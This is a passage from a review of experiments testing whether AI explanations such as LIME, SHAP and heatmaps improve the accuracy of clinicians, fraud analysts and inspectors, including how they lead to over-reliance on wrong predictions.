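The analysis does not separate LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, so its figure of 0.11 for feature attributions may not apply to any one of them. It also measures only accuracy, not how long people took. Attributions did not differ significantly from explanations that show similar examples (0.07) or counterfactuals (−0.02).

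### Doctors and heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. In the study, 457 clinicians saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions for other patients, some from a standard model and some from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Randomly selected clinicians also saw explanations laid over the images.

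| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Predictions and explanations | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

With the standard model, the explanations added 1.5 points. With the biased model, they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and this difference was not statistically significant. They could have recovered more if they had shown the clinicians that something was wrong and led them to ignore the predictions.

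Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) found a similarly small gain with 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was about seven more right answers in 875 readings and was not statistically significant. Practice may account for some of it, because the surgeons always saw the heatmaps last. When the heatmaps led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

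Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that measured the effect on clinical decisions, they classify 23 as positive, and they cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in the neurosurgeon study as an example. But 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction. Because the review accepts comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with AI alone, its count of positive studies is weak evidence of what explanations add.

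Several of the better studies in the review found no benefit from heatmaps. Adding coloured heatmaps to a model's predictions did not make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, lowered accuracy compared with the simplest AI support. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while they examined real patients for COVID-19 pneumonia, and did not change their diagnoses. That study came closest to normal practice, but the physicians received the heatmaps and predictions together, so it doesn't show the effect of the heatmaps alone.

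Some studies reported improvements in accuracy with attributions, but two of these had only nine and four participants and compared the same people before and after. Most of the studies in the review were small, with a median of ten clinicians.

### Fraud analysts with LIME and SHAP

Two experiments tested LIME and SHAP with professional analysts doing their usual work of reviewing payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model scores every transaction for risk. Software approves the safest and rejects the riskiest, and analysts check most of the rest.

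In the earlier experiment, Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three of these analysts to accept or reject transactions (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021). The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six features that mattered most. The researchers selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Average time |
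|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

The analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. Seeing its score made them faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than guessing. Adding explanations to the score appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant.

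Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the real proportion of fraud among such transactions, about 15%, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also increased the number of transactions to 500 for each kind of support.

The most important change was to measure money instead of accuracy. In their calculation, approving a fraudulent order of $100 costs the retailer $300, which includes the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate order of $100 costs $80, because the customer may give up on this purchase or on the shop altogether. A legitimate order that goes through is worth $400, including the customer's future purchases. If $F$ is the total value of the fraudulent orders approved, $B$ the value of the legitimate orders blocked and $L$ the value of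 all legitimate orders, the share of possible revenue lost is

$$\frac{3F + 0.8B}{4L}$$

| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 seconds |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 seconds |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 seconds |
| With random features as the explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 seconds |

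This time the score improved accuracy and saved almost half a minute per transaction. Neither LIME nor SHAP significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and SHAP made the analysts significantly slower. Explanations that listed random features did about as well as the real ones.

The row for LIME shows why the choice of measure matters. The analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, though the differences may be due to chance. Since 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, someone who approved every transaction would catch no fraud but still be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any of these conditions.

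LIME did make the analysts more confident. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with only the score. They also rated the available information much lower when the explanations were random. So they could tell sensible explanations from senseless ones, but this did not lead to better decisions.

The same three people took part in both experiments and went through the conditions in a fixed order. SHAP came first among the explanations and the random features came near the end, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by then. The results are good evidence against a large benefit in this job, but they can't rule out a small one. They also show that the design can easily change the conclusion. When half the transactions were fraudulent, the score seemed to make the analysts' performance worse, and explanations partly offset that harm. At the real rate of fraud,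 the score improved performance, so there was no harm for explanations to offset.

### Inspecting circuit boards and X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest results in favour of explanations. Its two experiments had the right control group and preregistered hypotheses, and the participants were people who normally do the job.

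In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a model's quality score and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Some also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. All of them saw a model's score, and some also saw a heatmap. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on normal images and on images with a defect or lesion.

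| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the model when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the model when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Judging by the reported standard errors, these gains were large, at about one standard deviation for the workers and half of one for the radiologists, compared with Haag's average of 0.09. The heatmaps did not slow either group down. Most of the workers with heatmaps beat the model, whose balanced accuracy was 95.6%.

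Jabbour and colleagues found a gain of only 1.5 points from explanations of a sound model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have trusted all the explanations less because they also saw some from biased models. This is possible, but the tasks in the two studies were also very different.

In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, people had to search a picture for something small, and once they found it they nearly had the answer. A heatmap shows them where to look. A worker who sees a highlighted component can compare it with the same component on the faultless board and know within seconds whether the model is right. But a fraud analyst who learns that the billing address raised the score still has to work out whether the customer is committing fraud. A neurosurgeon can usually see where a tumour is already, and a heatmap over it doesn't reveal its grade. Müller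 reviewed heatmap studies and also found that the task explains much of the variation in results.

Another result from the factory task fits this account. When Senoner and colleagues gave the task to online workers with no experience of circuit boards, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from being shown the right place. Senoner and colleagues had expected experts to benefit for a different reason, that they can check an explanation against what they know.

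A heatmap can help with inspection without being faithful to the model. The factory heatmaps were anomaly maps, which mark where a board differs from a faultless one, and were not produced by LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. A separate program that circled suspicious components might have worked just as well, but neither experiment tested this. The results therefore show that heatmaps can be useful for inspection, but not that people benefited from learning how the model reached its score. The benefit also depends on the heatmap marking the right place, which Grad-CAM does less well than radiologists on chest X-rays.

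### Over-reliance

With heatmaps, the factory workers were better at recognizing both right and wrong predictions. The radiologists improved because they followed the model more often when it was right, but they also overruled it less often when it was wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

Whether people gain from trusting a model more depends on how often it is right. For a yes/no decision, let $p$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $a$ the share of its right predictions that people follow and $o$ the share of its wrong predictions that they overrule. Then

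$$\text{people's accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,o$$

The radiologists' model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so $p$ was 0.9. Their overall accuracy was therefore about 71% with the score alone and 79% with heatmaps. The extra trust helped because the model was usually right. The radiologists mainly raised fewer false alarms, and they found just as many lesions as before. But if they had behaved the same way with a model that was right only 30% of the time, heatmaps would have lowered their accuracy from 62% to 60%.

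Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using a model about as accurate as the people it advised. Trusting such a model more brings little benefit, so explanations can help only if people learn when to trust it. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and confidence, while others also saw explanations, including words highlighted by LIME.

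In Bansal and colleagues' study, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Haag, summarising the study, also reports that explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers but, unlike Bansal and colleagues, credits them with an overall improvement.

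One likely reason is that an explanation makes an answer look well supported. LIME can find words that favour a wrong answer as well as a right one, and a reader who sees a few plausible words highlighted may stop looking for evidence against the answer. Haag also describes an investment game by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in which LIME explanations changed how much weight people gave to facts about a borrower. This sometimes led them to rely on wrong predictions and do worse than people who saw only the predictions.

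A study can miss over-reliance if the model is never wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians saw only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so anything that made them trust the advice more, even a meaningless explanation, would have improved their results. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have a different effect.

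Few medical studies test whether explanations make clinicians accept wrong predictions. Of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, only 11 considered the question and only six measured it explicitly. Two of the six found harm and two found a benefit. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, outside their main analysis, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the result doesn't depend on the faults of any particular attribution method.

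The two studies that found a benefit showed clinicians different information instead of trying to improve a heatmap. In one, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both approaches encourage people to compare possible answers before accepting the model's, but neither has been tested in a large trial.
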